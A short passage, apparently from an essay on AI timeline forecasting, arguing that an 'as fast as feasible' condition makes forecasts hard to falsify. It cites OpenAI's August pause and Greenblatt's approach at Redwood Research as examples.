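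However, this condition makes a forecast harder to prove wrong. If any pause counts as a failure to go as fast as feasible, forecasters could already excuse every later miss by citing OpenAI's two-week pause in August. Forecasters who use the condition should decide in advance how large a slowdown must be to count, and estimate the delay from smaller slowdowns. One compromise is in Greenblatt's forecasts at Redwood Research, which mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down but include delays from ordinary regulation, though he adds that this may be a mistake.
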